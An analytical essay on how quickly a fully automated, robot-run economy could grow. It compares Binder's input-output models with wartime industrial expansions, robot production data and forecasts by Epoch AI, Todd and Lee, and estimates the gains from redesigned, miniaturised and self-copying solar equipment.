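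Part 1 models that switch by removing all fossil fuels from the input-output table and replacing every three units of fuel energy with one of electricity, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Electricity demand rises by 42 per cent. At the costs projected for 2030, the maximum growth rate is 0.50 a year if nuclear plants supply all the power and 0.45 if solar panels with four-hour batteries do. At 2023 costs, the solar rate is only 0.37, which gives a doubling time of 1.9 years. Binder therefore expects an economy without fossil fuels to have a doubling time "closer to two years than one".

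Four hours of storage would not power factories through a night. In the same model, solar panels without batteries would allow growth of 0.68 a year if power were available at all hours, so four hours of batteries lengthen the payback time from about 1.5 years to 2.2. If every further four hours of storage added the same amount to the payback time, 12 hours would bring growth down to about 0.27 a year. A mixed grid would need less storage, and factories could do some of their most energy-intensive work by day.

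The main estimate in Part 1 doubles the capital needed for mining to allow for both poorer ore and cleaner power. This gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year before lags, considerably faster than in either of the fully electric economies. The table applies the same lags (one month for equipment and six months for structures) and consumption formula to all three cases, using the simple delay formula for the electric ones.

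| Growth rate a year, plants running day and night | Mining capital doubled | Nuclear power | Solar with four-hour batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before lags and consumption | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After lags | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| After lags and consumption | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Final doubling time, years | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The nuclear figures are probably too high, because a nuclear plant takes much longer to build than most structures.

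Redesigned production would start from a higher rate, which Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates at a maximum of 1 to 2 a year. Part 3 says the same consumption adjustment applies. With the same discount rate and η, the range falls to 0.6 to 1.3 a year, or a doubling every 7 to 14 months. Part 3 does not recalculate the effect of scarcer resources, which might differ because redesigned equipment would use other materials.

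### Starting from an economy built for consumers

All of these rates assume the economy already has the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth. Today's economy would first have to shift heavily towards machinery, metals and construction.

A simple calculation shows why the change need not take long. Suppose a fully automated sector starts from nothing, reinvests all its output and grows at a rate λ, while the rest of the economy stays the same size and gives it a share i of national output each year. If the economy uses c dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

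t = ln(1 + λc/i)/λ years.

With λ at 0.6 and c at 2.5, output doubles in 4.2 years if i is 13 per cent, which is about the share of output that the United States now invests in structures and equipment. If i is 0.1 per cent, output doubles in 12.2 years. Cutting outside investment by a factor of 130 only about triples the time to double, because after a few years the automated sector's own reinvestment far exceeds what it receives from outside.

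This calculation assumes that outside money can buy whatever the new sector needs. To find out whether existing industries could supply it, Binder built a model of the US economy with 71 industries, since the 398-industry version takes too long to solve. It works as follows:

1. Each industry starts with its present output and capital, and machines can already do all the work.
2. At each moment, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. An industry can stand idle, but it can't produce more than its capital allows.
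3. Only the output left after materials, replacements and consumption can become new capital.
4. Consumption stays at today's level and mix, so nobody becomes poorer, and net exports also stay fixed.
5. The planner aims for the largest possible economy with the fastest-growing mix of industries at the end of the period. By the turnpike theorem, another long-term goal would lead to much the same path.

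Machinery and metal output double within months. These industries are small, so moving a modest part of the economy's resources into them expands them a lot. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities are slowest, because energy is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a great deal of capital.

Every industry needs energy, so energy output is a useful measure of when the whole economy has doubled. At present working hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 years the second and 1.5 years the third. With plants running day and night, the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The last is close to the one-year doubling time that the model's maximum growth rate of 0.71 implies, so by then the economy has almost reached its fastest-growing mix of industries.

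Lags lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. Limits on saving matter less, as the next table shows. For plants that run day and night, it gives the years energy output takes to double once and then again.

| Largest share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
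| 30 per cent | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

Saving more than about 70 per cent of output brings almost no gain in the early years, because machine builders and construction firms can't turn the extra savings into new capacity, and the output of other industries can't replace theirs. Limiting saving to 50 per cent adds only two months to the first doubling without lags, but about six months to the second, when the machine-building industries are larger and could use the extra output.

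### Why scrapping old capital helps little

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. One version of the model lets the planner demolish some of this and recover a set fraction of the materials and components to build factories. Even an unrealistically high fraction brings the first doubling forward by only a few months.

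One reason is that people are using most of this capital. Knocking down occupied houses would lower living standards, which the model rules out. The other is that a house contains very little of what the growing industries lack. Timber, plaster and roof tiles can't replace machine tools or generators, and an empty shopping centre provides floor space at best. Putting off purchases of cars, fridges and furniture would also make a negligible difference, because such goods are less than 2 per cent of consumption.

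### What could make the transition slower or faster

A planner who knows the future would move faster than investors could. Binder expects heavy investment in automated factories, with buyers bidding against one another for scarce machinery and construction workers, so that the prices of physical goods rise at first. More people might even take factory jobs during the boom. In Caballero's model, an economy with little AI capital reaches a high-capital state only if investors are, for a time, more optimistic about returns than sober valuations would justify. The extra capital can remain after share prices fall.

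The model also assumes that machines can do every job from the first day. If automation arrived gradually, firms would probably have built many of the needed robot and machinery plants beforehand, which would shorten the wait. A single country could also save time by importing machine tools.

### Slower growth or a later start

Starting with the wrong mix of industry eventually delays growth by about two years. At the model's maximum growth rate of 0.71 a year, an economy with the right mix from the beginning would double in 1.0 years, quadruple in 2.0 and reach eight times its size in 2.9. Starting from today's mix, energy output takes 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years to reach the same multiples. The delay grows from 1.4 years to 1.8 and then 2.0, and hardly increases after that.

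Consumption lowers the growth rate, so its effect on the size of the economy increases the longer growth continues. After ten years, an economy growing at 0.32 a year is about a fifteenth as large as one growing at 0.59. A two-year delay followed by growth at 0.59 would leave the economy at just under a third of the size it would otherwise have reached, no matter how many years passed.

Scarcer resources also lower the growth rate. It falls with every doubling as ore gets poorer, and it drops once, by a large amount, when the economy gives up oil and gas. Cheaper solar panels and batteries could reverse part of that drop. With costs projected for 2035, the solar economy's maximum growth rate rises from 0.45 to 0.49 a year.

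## Checking the estimate against recorded industrial expansions

Individual industries have doubled their output in a year or less, mostly in wartime, but no whole economy has come close. The table gives doubling times for some of these expansions, calculated as the length of the period times 0.69, divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor. For example, US machine-tool output rose 4.2-fold in two years, so its doubling time was 2 × 0.69/1.44 = 0.96 years.

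| What grew | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merchant ships, tons built a year | 1941–43 | 19 | 6 months |
| Chinese electric cars built a year | 2020–22 | 5 | 10 months |
| US machine tools, dollars a year | 1939–41 | 4.2 | 12 months |
| US aircraft built a year | 1939–44 | 16 | 15 months |
| US metalworking output | 1940–43 | 3.3 | 21 months |
| Industrial robots in use in China | 2021–24 | 2 | 3 years |
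| US economy | 1940–43 | 1.6 | 4 years |
| Machine tools in use in US metalworking | 1940–44 | 1.7 | 6.6 years |
| Industrial robots in use worldwide | 2024–25 | 1.09 | 8 years |

### American machine tools in the Second World War

Machine tools are the closest historical test, because they equip the factories that make them as well as other factories. TIME's *MANUFACTURING* gives US deliveries of $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives the trade association's 1941 figure as $775 million, which lengthens the doubling time by less than a month.

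Growth then slowed. By December 1941, the industry was delivering $100 million of tools a month. The War Production Board, which directed US war industry, asked for $166 million a month in 1942. But *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) puts average deliveries between April 1942 and June 1943 at $100 million a month. If 1942 sales totaled $1.2 billion, output had doubled about every 14 months since 1939.

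Some accounts give much higher figures. According to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942), the board announced in December 1942 that output was fifteen times the 1939 level. In the same announcement, it said that orders worth over $1 billion would take nine months to fill, which implies only about seven times the 1939 rate. A committee of the U.S. Congress later recalled a more than tenfold rise within three years, but it was comparing output with the prewar average, which the Depression had lowered.

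Most of the growth came from extra labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943) shows the industry's workforce rising from 30,800 in January 1939 to 122,600 four years later. The average working week rose from 38 hours to a peak of 55. Over the whole of 1942, the workforce put in about 3.8 times as many hours as in 1939, while sales were about six times as high. Subcontracting, higher prices and better methods probably account for the difference.

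New factories mattered less. A group of 61 established firms employed 64 per cent of the industry's workers in October 1939 and 67 per cent in April 1943. The industry's geography changed little, which the bureau thought was probably because the quickest way to raise output is to use existing plants fully, since new ones are slow and expensive to build. Some firms did expand their plants. Cincinnati Milling Machine doubled its floor space between 1938 and Pearl Harbor, according to American Machinist's *Machining for freedom*.

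A robot-run industry could also add labour quickly by building robots. But it could fill the idle hours in its existing plants only once, and after that each doubling would need twice as many plants. The wartime record is therefore better evidence of how intensively factories can run than of how fast they can reproduce their own equipment.

US metalworking during the Second World War is good evidence for Binder's assumption that day-and-night running would get considerably more from existing equipment. The industry's output in 1944 was 3.8 times its 1929 level, although it had only about 50 per cent more tools. Ristuccia and Tooze calculate that output per tool rose by 119 per cent. Comparing 1944 with 1929 avoids most of the distortion from the Depression, when many machines stood idle. Some of the gain came from better tools, but the workforce had also more than doubled, so there were many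 more workers for each machine.

### Why the stock of tools grew so slowly

American metalworking plants had 896,000 machine tools at the start of 1940 and 1,518,000 at the end of 1944, according to Ristuccia and Tooze. At that pace the stock would have doubled in 6.6 years, even though yearly output had doubled in one year.

The industry's yearly output started very small compared with the stock of machine tools. Cincinnati Milling Machine built 17,511 machines in 1942, one in twelve of the national total, which implies a total of about 210,000. The stock at the start of that year was probably about 1.1 million. If every new tool had stayed in the United States and none had worn out, the stock would have grown by 19 per cent that year, a rate that would double it in four years.

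Output and stock double at the same pace only after growth has been steady for some time. The toolmakers would have had to keep doubling their output for several more years to reach that point, but there was no demand for so many tools. By 1943 the arms factories had most of the tools they needed, and many toolmakers were switching to munitions. TIME noted that the industry had produced ten normal years' worth of tools in 1942 and might have little to do until 1954.

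Germany put more of its resources into machine tools than the United States did, but at its 1938 to 1945 growth rate, its stock would still have taken about ten years to double. Both countries used their metalworking industries mainly to make weapons, so neither country's growth rate shows how fast machine tools could have multiplied if that had been the aim.

The war also gives a rough idea of the delay between ordering tools and using the weapons made with them. In 1942, TIME reported that most weapons then in use were six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940. That is about a year and a half in total, but part of it was time spent in order queues, which balanced growth would avoid.

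### Fast industries inside slower economies

Aircraft and ship production grew even more, and depended even more on workers from elsewhere. According to American Machinist, the US aircraft industry made fewer than 6,000 planes in 1939 with under 47,000 workers, and more than 96,000 in 1944 with 2.1 million. The workforce grew 45-fold and the number of planes 16-fold, though the later planes were much larger on average. Another 45-fold increase would have required 94 million workers, far more than the country had.

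Merchant shipbuilding rose from about one million tons in 1941 to 19 million in 1943. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1944) counts 1,722,000 shipyard workers in December 1943, up from 63,000 in January 1935. Steelworks, engine makers and power stations did not have to grow nearly as fast, because the shipyards could take a larger share of their existing output.

Electric cars are a peacetime example. China built about 1.4 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2020 and about 7 million in 2022. Its total vehicle output rose by only about 7 per cent over those two years, so most of the electric cars replaced petrol ones. Growth slowed as their market share rose, and the next near-doubling, to about 13 million, took two years. Chinese solar panel output also grew quickly, from about 180 gigawatts in 2021 to about 500 in 2023, before slowing sharply.

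A whole economy has no larger economy to draw on. The US economy grew by about 18 per cent a year from 1940 to 1943, a doubling time of about four years, even with millions of unemployed people to hire and a government that could tell factories what to make. That growth lasted only until the spare capacity was used up. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, doubling every seven years.

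These slower figures don't rule out faster doubling by machines, because in all of these economies new factories needed workers and households consumed much of the output. US metalworking is a useful middle case because it includes many industries that supply one another with equipment. It doubled in 21 months at its fastest, but it was also recruiting workers and using steel and electricity from other sectors.

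Production of machine tools, ships and aircraft doubled within several years when orders were unlimited. If none had, a yearly doubling for all of industry would look implausible, but their growth is far from enough to show that the estimate is right.

### Robots in use

The number of industrial robots in the world is growing much more slowly. Forethought says the last doubling took six years. The stock grew 9 per cent in 2025 to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the next doubling would take eight years.

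China's stock of industrial robots has grown faster, passing 1 million in 2021 and 2 million in 2024, as China Daily (2025) reported. China installed another 354,000 robots in 2025, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Even if it scrapped none, its stock grew by only about 17 per cent that year, a rate at which doubling takes more than four years.

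Weak demand probably explains the slow growth better than any limit on production. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 robots in 2024, 2 per cent fewer than two years earlier (International Federation of Robotics, 2025). Fanuc's record shows that robot makers had spare capacity during some of these years. Today's robots can do only a limited range of jobs, so the stock of robots would probably have grown slowly even if factories could have built them ten times as fast.

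Humanoid robots, by contrast, have grown fast from a very small base. According to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, 22 times as many as the year before, which implies about 50 in 2024. Another Chinese line, which opened in March 2026, assembles one humanoid every half hour and has a target of 10,000 a year.

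Tesla has been slower. In July 2026 it was still installing its first production lines for Optimus and did not tell investors how many robots it had built, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

### Epoch AI's forecast for a sudden rise in demand

Epoch AI asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It looked at past surges in demand and checked which factories and parts would run short.

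The analysis compared how much output multiplied each year before and after the shock in each past surge. The table's last column converts the growth rate after the shock into a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
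| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

In four of the six cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2. Epoch AI applies that range to current robot trends. Output of wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, now grows by about 22 per cent a year, a factor of 1.22. Multiplying this factor by 1.4 gives a doubling time of 16 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 8 months. For mature types of robot as a group, Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

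That range is close to most estimates for a robot-run economy, but this agreement only weakly supports them. The range comes from a handful of surges in single products, and the two cases outside it differ by a factor of almost four. The method also assumes that a shock multiplies existing growth, which is doubtful for a product like rubber that was hardly growing before the shock.

Checking the supply of parts gives a firmer limit. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. Epoch AI's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if robot makers bought them all.

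Reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Epoch AI thinks output could rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If the shock came at the end of 2027 and the rise took three years, reducer output would have to double every 7 to 11 months. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, which would cut the forecast to 1.7 to 5 million robots a year unless reducer output grew further.

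Factories would be easier. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would require about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would require up to 120,000 staff. A new plant takes at best 6 to 9 months to build in China, and usually two years or more in Western countries.

Epoch AI assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and largely leaves out robots that help build robots. It estimates how many robots could exist before an industrial explosion starts, so its forecast is a better guide to the starting point than to the doubling time afterwards.

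### A billion robots in five years

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a much higher figure in *How quickly could robots scale up?* Like Shulman, he starts from the mass of the world's cars. Carmakers produce about 90 million a year, at 1.5 tonnes each. If converted factories could produce half that mass in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might be possible in under five years.

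Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years takes almost 17 doublings, so each would have to take about three and a half months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* compared this to the wartime growth of aircraft output, and Todd acknowledged that even aircraft production had not grown tenfold a year for five years.

As with Shulman's estimate, parts would be the main obstacle. According to Epoch AI's parts list, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current output. In the LessWrong discussion, Todd also mentioned a suggestion that the batteries alone would require ten times the world's current lithium production. Ford has converted a car plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, so the assembly lines could be ready years before the parts.

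Todd also considers expansion without converted car factories. In many years, Tesla more than doubled its annual car output, and at one doubling a year the same growth would take 17 years. Many large companies have sustained growth of about 30 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take 44 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up expansion by a factor of two to ten, but we can't test this against the historical record.

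### Why sceptics expect a slower start

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype that matches a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Lee thinks no current humanoid is close to that standard. Lee was debating Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

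Lee's schedule implies surprisingly fast growth once production begins. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million in 10 to 20 years means doubling every 9 to 18 months, and growing to a billion in the same time means doubling every 7 to 14 months. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth and falling costs are fairly predictable once they start, and disagrees with the faster forecasts mostly about when machines will be good enough to begin.

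Much of Lee's doubt is about durability. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying, however quickly the factory can make more. Starship's delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate, but they still haven't. Lee is not sure why, but suspects repairs, human labour and thin profits. For the growth formula, Lee expects a lower yield and faster wear than the published estimates assume.

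The objection is serious for general-purpose robots, whose record of continuous work is still short. A commenter on Todd's estimate calculated that a car running 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and need 22 times as much maintenance as the average American car. The objection is weaker for the simpler, specialised machines that Drexler favours, because factories already run much of their fixed machinery day and night for years.

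Lee also stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. This challenges the premise that machines can do every task in the supply chain. Cotra replies that companies will have strong reasons to train AI on this kind of work, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Cotra sees a more than 50% chance that AI will be able to run and expand its own physical supply chain within ten years, while Lee sees a less than 10% chance within twenty.

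Some economists expect AI to have only a small effect on growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise US productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years, because firms would find it profitable for only about one task in twenty. His estimate is for an economy where people still do most of the work, so it doesn't contradict a yearly doubling after full automation. It conflicts with the assumption that full automation is near, but AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

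Jones and Tonetti's argument about weak links remains relevant for longer, because it applies however capable AI becomes at the tasks it can do. The wartime industries don't test this argument, because they could hire people to do whatever their machines couldn't.

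## How much redesigned equipment could shorten the doubling time

Engineers designed today's factories for expensive workers, low interest rates and decades of service, and Binder considers those designs poorly suited to a robot economy. Most estimates for automated industry still assume that it would expand as wartime toolmakers did, by building more of the machines it already makes. Part 3 of Binder's series estimates how much faster growth could be if production methods changed but used only technology that exists now or has existed in the past. The maximum growth rate rises from 0.68 a year to between 1 and 2, so the economy would double every four to eight months instead of every twelve. These rates assume that factories run day and night, construction is fast, and robots and computers cost what the central estimates predict. They leave out consumption.

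### Removing what exists only for people

Binder goes through every row of the tables of materials and capital, looking for purchases that an automated mine wouldn't make. For example, when a mining company buys lunch for its workers, the national accounts record the lunch as an input to ore. Offices and shops disappear. Factory buildings and vehicles stay but cost 10 per cent less, because they no longer need locker rooms, car parks or dashboards. Spending on lawyers, accountants and management consultants falls only partly, since a firm run by AI would still have to audit its accounts and decide where to invest.

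This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months. The largest savings come from office space, whether firms own it or rent it. Binder is rightly more confident in this change than in the others, because leaving out an office requires no new engineering. The 10 per cent saving and the cut in professional services are rough guesses.

### Running average plants like the best

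Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the productivity gap between average plants and the best. This would give manufacturers roughly 12 per cent more output from the same inputs, and Binder assumes 10 per cent for other industries. Half of the gain saves only labour, while the other half reduces every input, including machines and materials, by about 6 per cent.

Cutting every input by a small percentage raises the growth rate by a larger percentage. Suppose industry uses up 60 cents of materials and replacement parts for each dollar of output, leaving 40 cents for new capital. Cutting inputs by 6 per cent leaves 43.6 cents. Each unit of new capacity also needs 6 per cent less capital, so the growth rate rises by 16 per cent before allowing for lags.

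Little evidence supports the even split between labour and other inputs. Binder takes it from research on how technology changes over time, because no study has directly measured how the best plants differ from average ones in this respect.

### Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner

Low interest rates favour durable buildings and machines. Suppose a firm can put up a $100 million building that lasts 30 years or a $50 million one that lasts ten. At 5 per cent interest, either costs about $6.5 million a year. At 100 per cent, which is roughly what capital could earn in an economy that doubles every year, the durable building costs $100 million a year and the cheaper one $50 million. Such an economy grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would do most of its work after it had become a negligible part of industry.

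To estimate how much cheaper equipment could get, Binder assumes that firms already choose the best designs for an interest rate of about 5 per cent, and works out from this how much faster equipment would wear out if designers made it slightly cheaper. Cutting the cost by 10 or 20 per cent adds little wear. For larger cuts the formula gives implausible answers, because a foundation still has to bear its load and a cable still has to carry its current.

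Binder therefore also sets a ceiling on the possible savings for each type of equipment and building. These ceilings are the weakest numbers in Part 3 because they are not based on measurements from any real redesign. The AI model Claude chose them after listing the main components of each type and judging which could be lighter or simpler. Used on their own, the ceilings raise growth from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year. About half of that gain comes from buildings and other structures, so an error in the ceiling for factory buildings would affect the estimate far more than an error in the one for computers.

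### More labour and less machinery

Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8 per cent of the present wage. Much labour-saving equipment would then not be worth its cost. For example, a $1 million packing line that replaces ten workers earning $70,000 a year each pays for itself in 17 months. If the same labour cost 8 per cent as much, the line would take 18 years to pay for itself.

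Part 3 models this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between labour and machinery when their relative prices change. In the results, half of all industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than 50%, and half more than double the robots and computers they use in place of workers.

The elasticity comes from studies of small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to a fall of more than 90 per cent. The equation also doesn't identify a method that would work with half the machinery. Extra robots can replace a conveyor that carries parts, but they can't make a smelting pot produce twice as much aluminium. Binder advises against taking these numbers too seriously.

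### The best method from any year since 1947

Old factories provide better evidence because they actually ran with more workers and less machinery. Binder's model, described earlier, treats past economies as trading islands and picks the cheapest source of each good from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

Of the 398 industries in the 2017 table, 97 make something that Binder can compare with at least one older table. For the most comparable goods, the calculation uses tonnes, kilowatt-hours or other physical units. For many kinds of machinery it has to use sales adjusted for inflation, so an error in the price index becomes an error in the growth rate. The program takes data on heavy industrial materials mostly from the oldest tables, and data on most machinery from the 1987 table.

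The table combines the changes. The last row leaves out the elasticity calculation, because the old methods already show the effect of using more labour.

| Production methods | Maximum growth rate a year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12.2 |
| 2017 methods, without what exists only for people | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus older methods for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 |
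| 2017 methods with all four changes, central durability assumption | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| 2017 methods with all four changes, Claude's durability ceilings | 1.41 | 5.9 |
| Best method from any year, with offices, management and durability changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

The best-supported rate, 1.12 a year, is near the bottom of Binder's range. The top of the range, 2 a year, is higher than any rate in the table. Binder argues that the calculation misses some gains because each industry has to use one year's methods as a whole and can't combine the best parts of several years' methods.

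The old tables may also overstate the gains. Binder's capital figures value old buildings at much less than new copies would cost, and many of the buildings in use in 1947 probably dated from before the Depression.

All these rates describe an economy that already has the redesigned equipment. Binder, posting as djbinder, distinguishes growth that starts with "the stuff around today" from growth with equipment chosen to grow fast. But replacing the old equipment need not take long. If every new factory used the better designs, old factories would make up at most an eighth of the stock after three doublings. Engineers would need to finish and test those designs before the first doubling.

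### Making machines smaller

Feynman's estimate of five weeks for a robot-run machine shop depends mostly on the size of the machines. If a machine shrinks to a fifth of its length and its parts move at the same speed, each movement takes a fifth as long. A cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep removes 1/25 as much metal an hour, but the finished part contains 1/125 as much metal, so the job also takes a fifth as long. In general, a machine N times smaller works about N times faster.

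Feynman starts from the year one machinist would need to copy a full-size shop. Robots that never rest would need a quarter of that time, but Feynman doubles the result because they would be clumsier than people. That gives 26 weeks at full size, and about five weeks if N = 5.

If a 6.25-tonne full-size shop and an equal weight of miniature shops both spent 26 weeks copying themselves, the full-size shop would double to 12.5 tonnes, while the miniature shops would grow to 200 tonnes. Tiny lathes can't turn full-size shafts, so Feynman suggests copying the small machines as often as possible before building larger ones in stages.

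Some processes don't speed up like this. Small ovens lose heat faster for their size, and small electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the machines they drive. The next table shows how much these exceptions matter when N = 5.

| Share of the work that shrinking doesn't speed up | Time to copy the shop |
|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks |
| 10 per cent | 7 weeks |
| 25 per cent | 10 weeks |
| 50 per cent | 16 weeks |

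If a tenth of the work doesn't speed up, even much smaller machines would need at least two and a half weeks to copy themselves.

Precision is another difficulty. If a full-size bearing has to be accurate to ten micrometres, one a fifth as large has to be accurate to two. Feynman expects stiffness and accuracy to scale well, and machinists have long known how to make precise tools with less precise ones. But the edge of a cutting tool and the film of oil in a bearing don't automatically get thinner when the machine shrinks.

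The supply of materials is harder to miniaturise. Feynman guesses that a steelworks has to melt at least a cubic metre of steel at a time to avoid losing too much heat. One batch is enough for about 100 miniature shops, and a works melting five batches a day could supply 15,000. Each copy also needs about a kilogram of electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and other bought parts. Feynman imagines a billion shops on Baffin Island, in Arctic Canada, after three years. They would need a million tonnes of these parts, and the suppliers would have to double their output every five weeks, as the shops would.

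Miniature machine shops alone would therefore do little to speed up the whole economy's growth. Full-size machine shops can already reproduce themselves far faster than Binder's modelled economy can double. Growth would speed up much more if smelters, power stations and building sites could be miniaturized too, but heat loss and the need for full-size products make that difficult.

### A solar power system built to copy itself

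Energy is a good test of how far redesign could go, because every process uses it and physics sets a minimum for what a given system needs. One reader of Forethought's note objected that the energy needed to make solar panels would limit how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. Part 4 of Binder's series calculates that limit for a system designed to copy itself quickly.

The measure is energy payback time, the time a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. Better smelting could shorten it only modestly, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. Most of the gain comes from using less material. A present-day solar farm has glass and frames to survive 25 years outdoors, while Binder's system needs to last only one year.

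Its panel is a plastic film that machines roll out over the ground and fix with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick. At a sunny site averaging 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night, with an efficiency of 25 per cent and a fifth lost to dust, heat and wiring, the panel delivers

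200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre.

Making and installing a square metre takes about 4.1 million joules, which the panel generates in 1.2 days.

The rest of the system has a much longer energy payback time. Copper cables collect the power, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it to where industry needs it. Batteries store power for the night by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust, but they return only about 55 per cent of the energy put in. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the energy payback time is 10.4 days. Cables, converters and power lines account for nearly two-thirds of this. The payback time falls to 4.3 days without long-distance transmission and rises to 28 days with 3,000 kilometres of it.

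Building the factories that make the panels and cables takes energy too. In a slow economy, a smelter's output over many years spreads this energy so thinly that it hardly matters. But in an economy growing at a rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old and has had little time to repay its own energy. Binder estimates this cost for 36 processes and arrives at

1/g = 10.4 + 154g,

where g is the growth rate per day and 154g is the extra payback time due to the factories. The solution is g = 0.054, which means doubling in 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build factories raises the limit to about 16 days.

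Claude helped design the system and the factories, so many of the individual figures are uncertain. Binder tests the factory estimates by replacing them with the amounts of capital that American industry uses today. This raises the limit only to 32 days, so the conclusion that a solar-powered system could double in weeks doesn't depend on unusually light factories.

The system depends on new technology. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28 per cent efficiency, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. The panels would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium before the system reached 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's present energy use. At one doubling every 16 days, the system would grow fivefold in less than six weeks. Seawater contains far more iodine than those reserves, and other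 panel designs might avoid caesium.

The short service life is a smaller drawback than it seems. Even in an economy that didn't grow, replacing the whole system once a year would take about 3 per cent of the energy it produced, not counting the factories.

The 16-day figure is a limit for one sector and doesn't imply that the whole economy would double in weeks. Even with free energy, Binder's modelled economy would take five and a half months to double, because it would still need to make steel, machine tools and everything else. Faster growth would require similar redesigns throughout industry. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, because their long supply chains make it hard to calculate a limit from physics.

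### What learning curves suggest

Forethought uses learning curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it industry has made, to estimate how quickly future equipment might improve without designing it. Across various industries, cumulative production has to double between one and ten times for costs to halve. The figure is three doublings for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. For robots it is one doubling, according to the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the underlying data.

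Robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast, so Forethought expects the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. The table shows how this would affect an economy that starts with a doubling time of one year and speeds up smoothly.

| Doublings of the stock needed to double the growth rate | Growth of the stock before the doubling time falls to a month | Time this takes |
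|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-fold | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 1,700-fold | 4.0 years |
| 5 | 250,000-fold | 6.6 years |

In the first case, the doubling time falls to a month while the economy is still close to the sizes for which Binder estimated ore and fuel supplies. In the other two, industry would have to find far more materials and energy before the doubling time fell to a month.

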